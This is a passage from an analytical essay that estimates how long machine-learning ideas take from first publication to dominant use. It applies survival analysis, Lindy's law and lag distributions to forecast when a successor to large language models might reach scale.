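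| 5 | 6 | 1 (transformer) | 63% |
| 6 | 4 | 1 (human preferences) | 47% |
| 7 | 3 | 1 (diffusion models) | 31% |

Between years five and six, n falls by two because the transformer has succeeded and state-space models have dropped out. After year seven, only neural Turing machines and capsule networks are left, and neither has become dominant, so the share of ideas still waiting stays at 31%. By this estimate, the typical wait is six years, and about 69% of such ideas become dominant within nine. The five successful ideas alone have a median lag of five years and, by definition, a success rate of 100%.

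With only eight ideas, a standard 95% interval for the share still waiting after nine years runs from about 5% to 64%. Even this wide range assumes the eight cases are independent and fairly chosen, which they are not.

The calculation counts capsule networks as still waiting, so it requires no judgment about whether they have failed for good. This is sensible, because anyone in 2016 could have written off mixture of experts after 25 years. *Tricked by Truncation* (Van Den Bulte and Iyengar, 2011) showed that leaving out unfinished cases also creates a false impression that adoption becomes more likely the longer someone has waited. A forecaster who looked only at successful ideas might likewise conclude that an old, neglected idea was likely to succeed soon.

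### Larger studies

Thirteen hand-picked ideas are a poor substitute for a proper dataset. Several studies have measured how quickly machine learning methods or models spread, but none of those covered here follows a full set of ideas from first publication to dominance or failure.

*The Shrinking Lifespan of LLMs in Science* (Trišović, 2026) comes closest to measuring whether the lags are getting shorter. Trišović tracked 62 language models through more than 108,000 papers that cited them, and used another language model to separate the papers that used a model in their research from those that only mentioned it. Use of a typical model rose, peaked and declined, and the time to peak was 27% shorter for each later year of release.

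The study could watch older models for longer, however, and the peaks follow the length of the window closely.

| Year of release | Years of data | Age at peak | Peak age as a share of the window |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 7 | 4.0 | 57% |
| 2020 | 6 | 3.4 | 57% |
| 2021 | 5 | 2.9 | 58% |
| 2022 | 4 | 2.0 | 50% |
| 2023 | 3 | 1.5 | 50% |

To test whether the cutoff caused the trend, Trišović repeated the analysis with only those models that had at least four years of data. The yearly fall shrank from 27% to 18% but remained statistically significant, and Trišović takes this as evidence that the cutoff does not fully explain it. The check is weaker than it looks, because the 2019 models still had seven years in which to peak and the 2022 models only four. Stronger evidence is that only three models were still rising when the data ended, since many more of the recent ones should have been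 if the cutoff had produced the whole trend. Some of the shortening is therefore probably real, but the study measures how quickly scientists move from one model to the next, and nearly all of these models are based on the same idea, the transformer.

Truncation is easier to see in an older study. Wang and Zhang (2020), in *Using the Full-text Content of Academic Articles*, counted mentions of algorithms in 4,641 papers published from 1979 to 2015 at a leading conference on language processing. Bag of words, which treats a text as an unordered collection of words, took 30 years from its appearance to its peak. Support vector machines took 15 years, and word2vec, which turns words into lists of numbers, took two. All three peaked in 2015, the last year of the data, so the figures measure only the time from each algorithm's appearance to the end of the data.

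Other studies find faster adoption once an idea has caught on. *Innovation adoption* (2021) finds that take-off has become shorter for a handful of text-analysis algorithms, perhaps because researchers can now download working code instead of writing their own. *This Time Is Different* (2026), which covers 4.8 million papers, finds that generative AI spread through the sciences faster than deep learning or language processing had. Both results are plausible, but they leave out the years an idea spends in obscurity, which make up most of a long lag.

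There is similar evidence from outside AI. *How Do New Technologies Diffuse?* (Fink, Menéndez and Raffo) covers 31 technologies in 139 countries and finds that the delay before a country adopts a technology fell from 50 years for technologies invented before 1950 to 15 years for those invented after 2000. Nothing invented after 2000 could have shown a 50-year delay yet, so the comparison probably exaggerates the fall.

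A future study could avoid most of these problems by choosing ideas when they are published and following all of them. *When Technology Outruns Science* (2026), which studies how old language models are by the time researchers publish evaluations of them, recommends a similar approach for its own subject, including keeping every unresolved case in the data as censored.

### A trend or a single step

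The lags probably did get somewhat shorter. Four well-known ideas from 2014 to 2017 became dominant within seven years, and among the early ideas only the two doubtful additions were as quick. A good explanation is that the hardware, software and money were already there when the later ideas arrived.

The lags have shortened only in the stage before the result that won over the field. That result took 16 to 32 years to arrive for the early successful ideas and five years or less for the recent ones. After it, most ideas in both groups took only one or two years to reach scale.

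The cases can't show whether lags are still falling. No winner on the list dates from between 2001 and 2013, so the pattern fits a single drop around 2012 as well as it fits a gradual decline. Since then, lags have stayed between three and seven years with no clear trend. One of the two shortest, for reasoning, comes from an idea that is only four years old, so its lag could not have been longer than that.

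If lags dropped once and then levelled off, a successor's lag might be about as long as the transformer's, provided it can use the same equipment. A much shorter lag would be a reasonable expectation only if lags are still falling. And if some ideas still take as long as they used to, the evidence will arrive late. An obscure 2018 paper whose idea becomes dominant in 2040 would have a lag of 22 years, and no list of successes would include it until then.

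## Which past cases a successor would resemble

A successor to LLMs could rise as quickly as the transformer or wait as long as convolutional networks did. Much depends on how many of the things it needs will already exist when somebody publishes it. The earlier cases suggest five questions to ask about any new idea:

- Have companies already built enough suitable computers to train it at full scale?
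- Can its developers reuse existing software and skills?
- Does the training data exist, or can the system produce its own?
- Will anyone pay for it before it works well?
- Does it have to beat a method that is already good and still improving?

The table gives rough answers for a successor published in 2027 and for six past cases as they stood in the first years after publication.

| Idea and task | Full lag | Enough compute? | Tools and skills? | Data? | Funding? | Strong incumbent? |
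|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Backpropagation, image recognition | 42 | No | No | No | No | No |
| Convolutional networks, image recognition | 34 | No | No | No | Some | Later |
| LSTM, machine translation | 19 | No | Some | Some | Little | Yes |
| Diffusion models, image generation | 7 | Yes | Yes | Mostly | Some | Yes |
| Transformer, machine translation | 2 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Transformer, general assistants | 5 | Nearly | Mostly | Yes | After early results | No |
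| Successor to LLMs | ? | Probably | Partly | Depends on the approach | Yes, for well-known founders | Yes |

The cases with mostly favorable answers took two to seven years, and the others took 19 or more. We can't tell from this which conditions mattered most, because the first four all improved together once deep learning took off after 2012. For example, a successor that had the computers but not the data would have no close precedent among these cases.

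### Computers that already exist

Alexander's argument for a short lag is mainly about compute. *New Paradigms Won't Save You* argues that if somebody invents a new paradigm in 2030, any leading laboratory willing to bet on it could quickly supply enough compute to train models the size of a human brain. Byrnes similarly argues in *Foom & Doom 1* that companies had to build huge data centers and train a large pool of experts between 2018 and GPT-4, and that the next paradigm will not have to wait for either.

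In 2017, companies had enough computers for a training run nearly as large as GPT-3's, but they did not yet have a reason to pay for one. The supply of computers was probably a tighter limit after GPT-3, since GPT-4 took about 65 times as much compute. Developers of a successor paradigm would not have to wait for data centers to be built, but they would still have to persuade somebody to let them use one.

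How much persuasion they need depends on the size of the run, and guesses about that differ enormously. Byrnes expects the next paradigm to need at least 1,000 times less training compute than the LLMs of 2022. A commenter under *Foom & Doom 1* suggested 3 × 10²³ FLOP, which is perhaps what a human brain performs in a lifetime and about as much as GPT-3 used. The commenter put the cost at roughly $200,000 in 2025. Bouchard mentions a common estimate that the brain performs 10¹⁸ operations a second, or nearly 10²⁷ over 30 years. The table shows the cost of all three at the commenter's rate.

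| Basis of the guess | Training compute | Cost of one run |
|---|---|---|
| Byrnes: 1,000 times less than GPT-4 | 2 × 10²² FLOP | $13,000 |
| Commenter: a human lifetime | 3 × 10²³ FLOP | $200,000 |
| 10¹⁸ operations a second for 30 years | 9.5 × 10²⁶ FLOP | $630 million |

A graduate student with a grant could try many versions of an idea at $13,000, but at $630 million only a very rich company could try even one, and it would want good evidence first. Bouchard worried about the expensive case in particular, because commercial laboratories can afford such a machine but most researchers testing unproven ideas can't.

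Existing computers also have to suit the new method. Another commenter under *Foom & Doom 1* argued that graphics chips would run a brain-like network badly because its speed would be limited by how fast a machine can move data between units. The commenter took the supporting figures from a chatbot without checking them all, so they are weak evidence. Capsule networks may have had a similar problem, though. So far, at least one laboratory outside the LLM mainstream has chosen standard chips. Ineffable Intelligence, a London company that David Silver founded to pursue learning from experience, will use Google Cloud's newest Nvidia processors, as Adshead (2026) reports in *Ineffable Intelligence strikes Google Cloud deal for Vera Rubin GPU power*.

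### Software and skills

In the EA Forum exchange, Byrnes also said that a new paradigm would have better software than LLMs had in 2018, such as PyTorch and JAX, two free packages for building and training neural networks. Bouchard pointed out that PyTorch had been public since January 2017 and that JAX came out in December 2018. Byrnes answered that the tools had become much better since then. A feature added to PyTorch in 2023 makes some programs run up to twice as fast, and free software now exists for nearly every task in a large training run, from saving progress to spreading the work over many machines.

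The commenter titotal objected that people had presumably optimized much of this for today's models. If today's approach fails, some of the software will carry over, but the new approach will probably have its own bottlenecks. The comment compared Byrnes's argument to concluding in 2020 that LLMs should take no time to build because so much engineering had gone into Google's search engine.

Byrnes accepted that only some of the tools would transfer, but replied that the search-engine comparison was better than titotal thought. In the early 2010s, programmers developed tools for storing data and running programs across many computers, mostly without neural networks in mind, and deep learning researchers later benefited from them. People also use JAX for calculations unrelated to deep learning. Bouchard agreed about the general-purpose tools but doubted that PyTorch would be much use outside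 deep learning, and did not know whether it would be useful for unfashionable ideas within the field.

The disagreement is therefore mostly about how different the successor will be. *New Paradigms Won't Save You* uses a family tree to frame this as a question of which ancestor human-level AI and LLMs will share. LeCun expects that ancestor to be deep learning, in which case most of the software and experience would carry over. Gary Marcus, a longtime critic of LLMs, expects a combination of deep learning and something else, in which case less would carry over. Diffusion models, which reused existing networks and graphics cards, are a fair precedent for the kind of successor LeCun expects.

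Poorly adapted software may also delay a successor less than titotal's objection suggests. Byrnes (2026), in *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, guesses that engineering work specific to the hardware and training setup could make a hasty first version perhaps 20 times as efficient. Many months later, further work might still bring a factor of three. A 20-fold handicap would make early results look bad, and researchers might permanently abandon some good ideas because of it. But once a large company wants to remove the handicap, the work is familiar and many people can do it.

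### Data

Web pages and books had accumulated for decades before anyone trained an LLM on them. Few alternatives to LLMs have a comparable stock of existing data.

Silver's approach avoids the problem by having a system produce its own data. This works well when software can score the results, as in games and formal proofs, but Bouchard doubted that it would work more widely. Reinforcement learning without imitation had mastered Go but failed in StarCraft, a video game with far more possible actions at any moment. DeepMind's successful StarCraft program, AlphaStar, first learned from recordings of human games.

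Bouchard's other argument about data has fared worse. The October 2025 post predicted that LLMs would not rapidly improve at working as agents on a computer, because no collection of such tasks is nearly as large as the internet's text. Within months they had improved a great deal. In a February 2026 interview with Byrnes, Liron, who hosts the podcast *Doom Debates*, described giving an agent a job that would have taken a weekend of focused work, which it finished in 30 minutes. The lack of data seems to have been a smaller obstacle than it looked, at least in programming, where a computer can often test whether the answer works.

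World models are somewhere in between. They can learn from video, which is plentiful, but most video doesn't record the actions that produced each change. Data on robots handling objects is much scarcer. A world model for controlling robots could therefore be delayed by a lack of data, as image recognition was before ImageNet.

### Money for unusual ideas

Bouchard also thought a new idea would have trouble getting funded, because there seemed to be little interest in fundamental research outside the mainstream. Even Richard Sutton, who is famous, had said such funding was hard to get. Bouchard wrote that if a paper with the key insight already existed, its author was probably unfunded and working on an LLM for a McDonald's drive-through.

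Investors did not behave that way in 2026. In April, Ineffable Intelligence raised $1.1 billion in a seed round, normally a company's first and smallest. The round was a European record and valued the company at $5 billion, according to 中财网's *DeepMind六将加盟AI实验室 强化学习冲刺超级智能* (2026). The company wants to build superintelligence with the reinforcement learning methods behind DeepMind's game-playing programs, according to Kahn's *Ineffable Intelligence adds six "cofounders"* (2026). Two months before the investment, Byrnes had told Liron that reinforcement learning was "kind of a forgotten backwater these days".

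World models have attracted money too. Odyssey, which builds simulations of the physical world, raised $310 million in June at a valuation of $1.45 billion (Dotson, 2026, *Odyssey raises $310M at $1.45B valuation to transform AI model simulation*). Its backers include Amazon and the investment arms of the chipmakers Nvidia and AMD (The Irish Times, 2026, *Amazon backs AI start-up developing models to simulate physical world*). In September, Emulate, a startup by former DeepMind researchers, was reportedly in talks to raise up to $700 million (Dina, 2026, *Former DeepMind world-model researchers' startup Emulate in talks to raise $700M*). LeCun has left Meta for his own startup, AMI, which also builds world models. *A toddler beats ChatGPT* (Dina, 2026) covers a talk in which he explained why he thinks LLMs are a dead end.

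Ineffable's and Odyssey's funding rounds total $1.41 billion. That is under 1% of the "hundreds of billions of dollars" that Byrnes says people had put into LLMs by 2025. It is still ample for testing an idea, unless each test costs $630 million, in which case it would pay for only two.

Bouchard's claim is still plausible for unknown researchers. Silver led the AlphaGo project, LeCun has won the Turing Award, and their ideas are also well known. The smallest of these investments went to a less famous founder, Biwei Huang of the University of California San Diego. Her company, Aether AI, raised $20 million to build world models of cause and effect for robots, according to Dina (2026), in *Aether AI raises $20mn to build causal world models*. That is a fiftieth of Ineffable's total, though it would pay for 100 runs at $200,000 each. Investors may also be hoping for useful robots or simulations,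 whether or not these lead to human-level AI.

The money available today would probably shorten the time an idea takes to reach scale if a prominent researcher has already taken it up. It would help much less with an idea that few researchers have seen, such as one published in a thesis written in Finnish.

### A strong incumbent

LLMs would be harder to displace than phrase tables or support vector machines were, because they do a far wider range of work and companies are spending heavily to improve them. Alexander and Byrnes both expect this to hold a new paradigm back for a while, although both think the lag could be short.

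A successor would probably resemble diffusion models most closely. They appeared when GANs were new and improving quickly, and they drew little attention until they could produce equally good pictures five years later. The transformer also faced a strong incumbent, in translation, but beat it from the start. A successor would resemble the transformer if it beat LLMs in its first paper, but most new methods start out worse, as diffusion did.

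The comparison with diffusion is imperfect because generating pictures is a much narrower task than general intellectual work. Diffusion researchers could see whether their method was catching up by looking at the pictures, but researchers working on a successor may have to compare a system that can do very little with one that can write software and prove theorems.

Incumbent LLMs are less of a barrier to a successor than they might be, for two reasons. First, the new laboratories don't need LLM companies' permission to try something else, so Alexander's argument that those companies won't risk a new paradigm matters less than it would have a few years ago. Second, a successor could start where LLMs are weak, most obviously in robotics. *Foom & Doom 1* says an early version might make money there while attracting little interest as a route to human-level AI.

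### A successor that learns like AlphaZero

Byrnes expects the successor's abilities to develop differently from those of every case in the table. An LLM gains a lot of competence early by imitating human text, but going beyond what people already know is then harder. A system that learns without imitation has to build its abilities from nothing, as AlphaZero did in chess, and would show little competence for most of that time. But once it could reach human-level understanding on its own, the same learning process should take it further with little extra work.

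In *Foom & Doom 1*, Byrnes guesses that once the new paradigm does anything that looks impressive and general, another 0 to 30 person-years of research would be enough to reach superintelligence, meaning AI that figures things out much better and faster than people in essentially every field. In the forecast *AI 2027*, which assumes that LLMs continue to improve, the same stretch takes millions of person-years. Byrnes expects the new paradigm to go from seeming irrelevant to superintelligence in zero to two years. At the low end, a single training run might go from one to the other within a week.

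These zero to two years cover only the last part of the full lag, and Byrnes says that reaching the start of that part takes a lot of work.

Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, replied under the post that weaker versions of the new paradigm would come first and that developers could combine them with LLMs, which would make progress more gradual. He also expected the paradigm to work first on a very large cluster. He thought that more than a year before anyone could train a superintelligence on one gaming GPU, somebody would use far more hardware to train a system that automates large parts of AI research.

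Byrnes expects a sudden rise mainly because he thinks intelligence has a fairly simple core, which LLMs lack. Greenblatt objected that a simple core doesn't imply quick development. A 30-page guide could explain much of how modern LLMs work, but getting them to their present state still took many years of research.

They also disagreed about imitation. Greenblatt thought that almost any learning method could make some use of human examples, and that developers would add them because they want results early. Byrnes replied that if Alice had a module in her brain that made her repeat whatever she heard Bob say in the same situation, the module would get in the way of her understanding. He argued that predicting what Bob would say is useful, but different from saying it. Greenblatt answered that the name doesn't matter, as long as human data helps a system pass through the human range more gradually.

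The history of Go fits Greenblatt's account better. DeepMind first gave AlphaGo a head start by training it on human games, and only later trained AlphaGo Zero without them. A company trying to keep investors happy would also have good reason to use a head start first.

### How long the human range takes

Greenblatt also pointed out that chess and Go programs took many years to get from amateur level to beyond the best players. Byrnes could answer that most of those years went into older methods. Between hours 15 and 40 of a single training run, AlphaGo Zero rose from about the level of the world's 1,000th-best player to somewhat above the best.

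Greenblatt used that run to estimate how much compute the climb requires. A skilled player is about two standard deviations above the median, which means better than roughly 98% of players. A strongly superhuman program would be about 7.5 above it, so the gap is 5.5. If every tenfold increase in compute adds g standard deviations, the increase needed is

10^(5.5 / g)

Greenblatt put g at 2 to 4 for AlphaZero, which implies about 24 to 560 times as much compute. The comment rounds this to 30 to 300. For AI in general, he expected g to be only about 1.2 near top human level. If g were 1.2 throughout, about 38,000 times as much compute would be needed.

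These factors matter only if the new paradigm already uses most of the available compute when it reaches the level of a skilled human. In that case, further progress would have to wait for bigger computers. The table assumes that training compute doubles every six months, the pace Sevilla and colleagues estimated for the years after 2010, and that nobody improves the algorithm.

| Increase in compute needed | Doublings | Years at two doublings a year |
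|---|---|---|
| 30 times | 4.9 | 2.5 |
| 300 times | 8.2 | 4.1 |
| 38,000 times | 15.2 | 7.6 |

But if a skilled-human system needs only a small cluster, its developers could rent 300 times as much hardware almost at once, and the climb might take weeks. Alexander's point about existing data centers therefore makes the sudden rise Byrnes describes more likely, even though Alexander expects a new paradigm to continue at about the pace of LLMs. Greenblatt also described scaling up as fairly fast, especially with the data centers for LLMs "still just lying around", but expected that making the algorithm as efficient as the brain would be slower.

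### What LLM efficiency suggests

Whether algorithms improve slowly or in one step is partly an empirical question, which Byrnes revisits in *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*. The last stretch of a new method's development will be long if the method needs thousands of person-years of small improvements to become efficient, but it could be short if researchers get near the limit of its efficiency quickly.

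Byrnes concludes that LLM researchers got near the limit fairly quickly. He estimates that, apart from the transformer and the right training settings, better learning algorithms have improved training efficiency less than tenfold since 2018. He attributes a factor of two or three to mixture of experts, less than 1.5 to five other well-known changes combined, and perhaps two to everything else, which multiply to at most nine.

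Other estimates are far higher. Epoch AI has estimated that the compute needed for a given result halves every eight months, which would be a factor of about 4,000 in eight years. Byrnes thinks this is mostly because the transformer's advantage over the LSTM grows with scale. As companies train larger models, the method counts a growing benefit from that one change as new progress. Experiments by Gundlach and colleagues are consistent with this. The innovations they tested in small models explained less than a factor of ten of the 22,000-fold efficiency gain that an earlier study had estimated for 2012 to 2023.

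A smaller example shows what else has improved. Karpathy's program nanochat trains a model that matches GPT-2 on a set of reasoning and knowledge tasks for $73. Training GPT-2 cost about $43,000 in 2019, or 600 times as much. Byrnes suggests a rough breakdown:

6 (cheaper hardware) × 5 (learning algorithms) × 2.5 (engineering) × 8 (better data) = 600

These are guesses that happen to multiply to the right total, and Byrnes admits he has no experience training LLMs. Even if they are right, the improvements other than cheaper hardware multiply to a factor of 100 over seven years, which is a lot for a method supposedly near its limit. Byrnes would leave out the data, because he expects the next paradigm not to depend on training data for its abilities. That reduces the factor to 12.5. He also expects it to need so little compute that researchers could test improvements much faster. Both adjustments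 are reasonable for the brain-like system he has in mind, but a world model trained on video would depend on data much as LLMs do.

LLMs may be a poor guide to a successor in any case. Many past gains grew with compute, which Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* treats as weak evidence against projecting future progress from the past. An algorithm that is efficient early on can still take years to reach scale, as the transformer did in the five years before ChatGPT.

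### AI systems that do some of the research

No earlier idea was developed with AI help on anything like today's scale. In a September 2026 post on measuring the pace of AI development, Anthropic estimated that Claude, under human supervision, led 26% of the company's AI research and development work in August, up from less than 1% in February. The estimate relies on ratings by Anthropic's own models.

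This should shorten the lag, but it's unclear by how much. If AI systems did 26% of the work in no time and the rest took as long as before, research would go about 1.35 times as fast, and a five-year lag would shrink to 3.7 years. The true effect could be smaller, because nobody may otherwise have done some of that work, and because training runs take time no matter who plans them. It could also become much larger if the share keeps growing as it did in 2026. AI agents already do well at jobs like adapting software to a new method, which weakens titotal's objection about tools.

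Byrnes expects less from this. *Foom & Doom 1* puts LLMs in the same category as PyTorch and Google, as helpful tools for whoever finds the next paradigm. It also compares the search for that paradigm to the Riemann hypothesis, which had been open since 1859 and might have a simple proof that nobody had found. AI helped to prove the hypothesis in November 2026, so the comparison now favors people who expect AI to make such discoveries. But a learning algorithm is harder to check than a proof, so success in mathematics may not carry over.

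AI-assisted research can also lengthen the lag. Companies use it mainly to improve LLMs, and every improvement raises the standard a new method must meet before anyone pays attention. A successor would get the full benefit of AI-assisted research only after a company decided to back it, so that research would probably shorten the years after that decision more reliably than the years before it.

### Laboratories that choose to wait

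The other new condition, that a developer may delay its work for safety, mostly has the opposite effect. On November 30, 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that the company had put off pretraining its next model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment. As an experiment, it will also wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for capabilities research. Developers of the earlier ideas often lacked computers or money, but they did not hold back large training runs for safety.

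Six weeks is about 2% of a five-year lag. Forecasters at the AI Futures Project estimated in December that the training delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days. Longer delays, agreed among several companies, would matter more.

The effect of a delay would depend on what the successor needs. If it needs enormous training runs, as LLMs do, a general delay would hold it back directly. Forethought sees moderate evidence that restricting algorithmic research would do little without limits on compute, since many improvements become more valuable as compute grows. But a delay that covers only the largest LLMs could give a rival more time to catch up. Anthropic is continuing its smaller-scale research, and early work on a new paradigm would also be small-scale.

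If Byrnes is right about compute, delay would be very hard to enforce. *Foom & Doom 1* estimates that tens of thousands of groups worldwide could train the new kind of system once they knew how. Byrnes thinks a deliberate slowdown would then require one group to be far ahead, keep its algorithm secret, and use its lead for testing, and he expects that to gain months at best.

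## From past lags to a forecast

To forecast when a successor to LLMs will reach scale, a forecaster has to add up two waits:

total wait = discovery wait + idea-to-scale lag

Both are uncertain, so the forecast is a probability distribution over dates. It covers when the successor paradigm comes into dominant use, which may not be when AI reaches human level.

### What the published numbers cover

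Several people have put numbers on parts of this sum, but the numbers are hard to compare because they cover different things.

Alexander's figure in *New Paradigms Won't Save You*, a 25% chance within three to five years, covers only the discovery wait.

Bouchard put the chance of AGI by the end of 2032 at well under 0.1%, lower than the chance that the Green Party's candidate wins the US presidency in 2028. That figure covers every route to AGI, including LLMs, so it isn't an estimate of the lag. Bouchard's only statement about the lag was that seven years or less was extremely unlikely. Byrnes first read this as under 10% and later as under 0.1%, and said that "under 20%" would not have been worth a reply. Bouchard answered that the phrase didn't refer to a particular number.

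Byrnes suggested starting from about even odds on seven years or less, because some things in AI take less time than that and others take more. *Foom & Doom 1* separately gives "probably 5 to 25 years" from 2025 until the new paradigm produces superintelligence. At most two of those years would come after the paradigm stops looking irrelevant, so it would be undiscovered or obscure for most of the wait.

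LeCun's date of 2034 or later is for reaching human-level AI through his own program. 金 (2026) reports in *“经验时代”的ChatGPT时刻何时到来？* that Sutton now gives a 10% chance of understanding intelligence deeply by 2030 and a 50% chance by 2040. He had earlier given 25% for 2030.

| Estimate | Discovery wait | Lag | End point |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alexander: 25% within 3 to 5 years | Included | Assumed short | Invention of a new paradigm |
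| Bouchard: under 0.1% by the end of 2032 | Included | Included | Human-level AI by any route |
| Byrnes: about 50% within 7 years | Left out | Included | Human-level AI |
| Byrnes: probably 5 to 25 years | Included | Included | Superintelligence |
| LeCun: at least a decade from 2024 | None, if his program is right | Included | Human-level AI |
| Sutton: 50% by 2040 | None, if his program is right | Perhaps only part | Understanding intelligence |

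### Lindy's law

Alexander defends Lindy's law in *The Sigmoids Won't Save You* (2026) with the example of someone who knows nothing about geysers and walks past one. If a sign says that it last erupted 100,000 years ago, an eruption within the next hour would be a remarkable coincidence, because the walker would have arrived at the very end of a very long cycle. If the sign says ten minutes ago, an eruption within the hour seems quite likely.

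To turn this into a formula, let T be the full length of the gap between one breakthrough and the next, and let t be the part that has already passed. Suppose we are at a random moment in the gap, so the fraction t/T is equally likely to be anything between 0 and 1. The next breakthrough comes within d years if T is at most t + d, or in other words if t/T is at least t/(t + d). The chance of that is 1 − t/(t + d), which simplifies to

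P(wait ≤ d) = d/(t + d)

The chance of an eruption within an hour is 60/(10 + 60), or 86%, for the geyser with the ten-minute sign, and about one in 877 million for the other.

Setting d equal to t gives a probability of 50%, so the median wait is as long as the time that has already passed. For any other probability p, the formula gives d = t × p/(1 − p). At 25%, d is a third of t, and at 75%, d is three times t.

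| Last advance on Alexander's list | Years since (t) | 25% chance within | 50% chance within | 75% chance within |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer, 2017 | 9 | 3 years | 9 years | 27 years |
| Modern deep learning, 2010 | 16 | 5.3 years | 16 years | 48 years |

The 25% and 50% columns match Alexander's figures. The distribution has such a long tail that the average wait is infinite, so the law gives a median but no expected date. The long tail is also why halving the median overstates the 25% point, as Alexander notes.

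The two rows start from different kinds of events. The transformer paper was published in 2017, but 2010 is roughly when deep learning became practical, about 40 years after backpropagation was first published. If we count from one idea's takeoff to the next idea's takeoff, the wait already includes a lag, so adding another would count it twice. If we count instead from the publication of backpropagation in 1970 or convolutional networks in 1980, t is 56 or 46, and the 25% point moves from about five years to between 15 and 19 years.

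### Objections to the law

Commenters on Alexander's post objected, among other things, that the prediction varies widely with the date it is made. In 2018 it would have given a median of one year. In 2007, 40 years after the multilayer networks on Alexander's list, it would have given a median of 40 years and only a 7% chance of a breakthrough within three years, which is how long the breakthrough took by Alexander's dating.

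Another reader replied that such errors balance out. They do if people ask the question equally often throughout a gap, because the law's estimates are too short in the first half and too long in the second. But people probably ask more often soon after a breakthrough, when AI is in the news, so their estimates would be too short on average.

Some commenters objected to the logic. The derivation starts with the chance of this much time having passed, given the length of the gap, and ends with the chance of each length, given the time that has passed. To reverse a probability like that, one needs some prior belief about how common long gaps are. One commenter pointed out that Lindy's law does follow from a suitable prior, one in which the share of gaps longer than x falls in proportion to 1/x. If it falls in proportion to 1/xᵏ instead, the formula becomes

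P(wait ≤ d) = 1 − (t/(t + d))ᵏ

With t at 9, the median wait is 3.7 years if k is 2, 9 years if k is 1, and 27 years if k is a half. We can't infer from the history of AI that k is 1.

The choice of starting event matters even more. One reader argued that the brain is an analog machine, and that copying it might be as big a step as digital computing was. Counting from the start of digital computing would make the median wait about 80 years. The formula then gives an 11% chance within ten years, compared with 53% when we count from the transformer.

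Lindy's law also ignores everything except the time since the last event. If we knew how often breakthroughs happen, that time would be irrelevant. Alexander's list has two breakthroughs of the right size, deep learning and the transformer, in the 59 years since 1967, or one every 29.5 years. If they arrive at random at that rate, the chance of another within ten years is 1 − e^(−10/29.5), or 29%. An estimate from two events is very uncertain, though Lindy's law uses only one.

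Alexander thinks that the law overstates the wait, because far more people now work on AI and AI systems are starting to help. If we count research effort instead of years, and suppose that effort doubles every three years, matching all the effort since 2017 would take a little under three more years. That becomes the new median wait, and the chance of a breakthrough within ten years rises to 91%. This calculation assumes that discoveries don't get harder as the easy ones run out, but Alexander thinks that in most fields they do, and that the added difficulty roughly cancels the growth in researchers.

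Under reasonable assumptions, the chance of discovery within ten years therefore ranges from 11% to 91%. Alexander's 53% is a sensible middle estimate, but it also depends on assumptions.

### Adding the lag

If the lag is L years, a successor can reach scale within h years only if somebody publishes the idea within h − L years. Lindy's law then gives

P(total wait ≤ h) = (h − L)/(t + h − L)

when h is longer than L, and zero otherwise. With t at 9 and a lag of three years, the chance within ten years is 7/16, or 44%.

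The table also uses lags of seven and 20 years. Among the winners published since 2014, the shortest lag is three years and the longest is seven. The shortest of the early lags is close to 20 years.

| Lag | Within 10 years | Within 20 years | Within 30 years | Median total wait |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 53% | 69% | 77% | 9 years |
| 3 years | 44% | 65% | 75% | 12 years |
| 7 years | 25% | 59% | 72% | 16 years |
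| 20 years | 0% | 0% | 53% | 29 years |
| Equal weight on 3, 7 and 20 | 23% | 41% | 67% | About 22 years |

Equal weights are arbitrary. A forecaster who thinks long lags are now rare might give the 20-year lag a weight of one in ten and split the rest evenly, which raises the ten-year chance from 23% to 31%.

The lag matters most for near-term forecasts. Compared with no lag, a seven-year lag halves the chance of success within ten years but lowers the chance within 30 years by only five percentage points. This weakens Alexander's conclusion more than he acknowledges. He argues that even people who insist a new paradigm is needed should give a 25% chance of success by roughly the dates that believers in LLMs expect. That works if the lag is close to zero, but with the transformer's five-year lag, the date by which the chance reaches 25% moves from 2029 to 2034.

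Adding the waits this way also assumes that the lag doesn't depend on when the discovery happens. Alexander gives a reason to doubt this, since he expects the leading companies to ignore new paradigms for as long as LLMs keep improving. *The Sigmoids Won't Save You* applies Lindy's law to that improvement too. It has lasted seven years, counting from 2019, so the chance that it ends within the next two is 2/(7 + 2), or 22%, the figure in the post. The same formula gives 59% for the next ten years.

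If a successor needs both a discovery and an end to progress in LLMs, and the two are independent, the chance of having both within ten years is 53% × 59%, or 31%. This doesn't include any time for scaling up. Requiring both is probably too strict now that investors are funding laboratories outside the LLM companies, but anyone who accepts both of Alexander's arguments should estimate about 31% instead of 53%.

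### If the key paper already exists

Byrnes may be right that somebody has already published the key idea. If so, we would not have to wait for its discovery, and part of the lag would already be over. The forecast would then depend on how much of the lag is left.

Let S(x) be the share of eventual winners that take longer than x years to become dominant. For an idea that has already waited a years, the chance of dominance within the next h years is

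1 − S(a + h)/S(a)

Suppose again that lags follow an exponential distribution with a mean of 15 years. S(x) is then e^(−x/15), and the ratio is e^(−(a + h)/15) / e^(−a/15). The a cancels, leaving e^(−h/15). The chance of reaching scale within the next ten years is therefore 1 − e^(−10/15), or 49%, whether the paper came out last month or in 1990.

Other distributions don't have this property. The table gives the chance of dominance within ten years for ideas of three ages.

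| How lags are distributed | Idea is 5 years old | 10 years old | 20 years old |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exponential, mean of 15 years | 49% | 49% | 49% |
| Evenly spread from 0 to 30 years | 40% | 50% | 100% |
| Lindy's law | 67% | 50% | 33% |
| Half exponential with mean 5, half with mean 30 | 46% | 38% | 30% |

If every lag ends within 30 years, an old idea should reach scale soon. In the two bottom rows, the longer an idea has already waited, the longer it is likely to have left. The last row is probably the closest to the historical record, because the early successes took about 30 years on average and the recent ones about five. In a mixture like this, the quick ideas succeed early, so an idea that is still obscure after 20 years is probably one of the slow ones. A forecaster therefore can't simply subtract ten years from the usual lag if the right idea is already ten years old, as Byrnes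 imagined.

The average lag affects the forecast more than the shape of the distribution does. If lags are exponentially distributed, the chance of reaching scale within ten years is 86% with a mean lag of five years and 28% with a mean lag of 30 years.

If nobody has published the key idea yet, we can add Alexander's discovery wait before the exponential lag, keeping the lag's mean at 15 years. The chance of reaching scale within ten years then falls from 49% to 17%. If there is an even chance that the key paper already exists, the combined chance is 33%.

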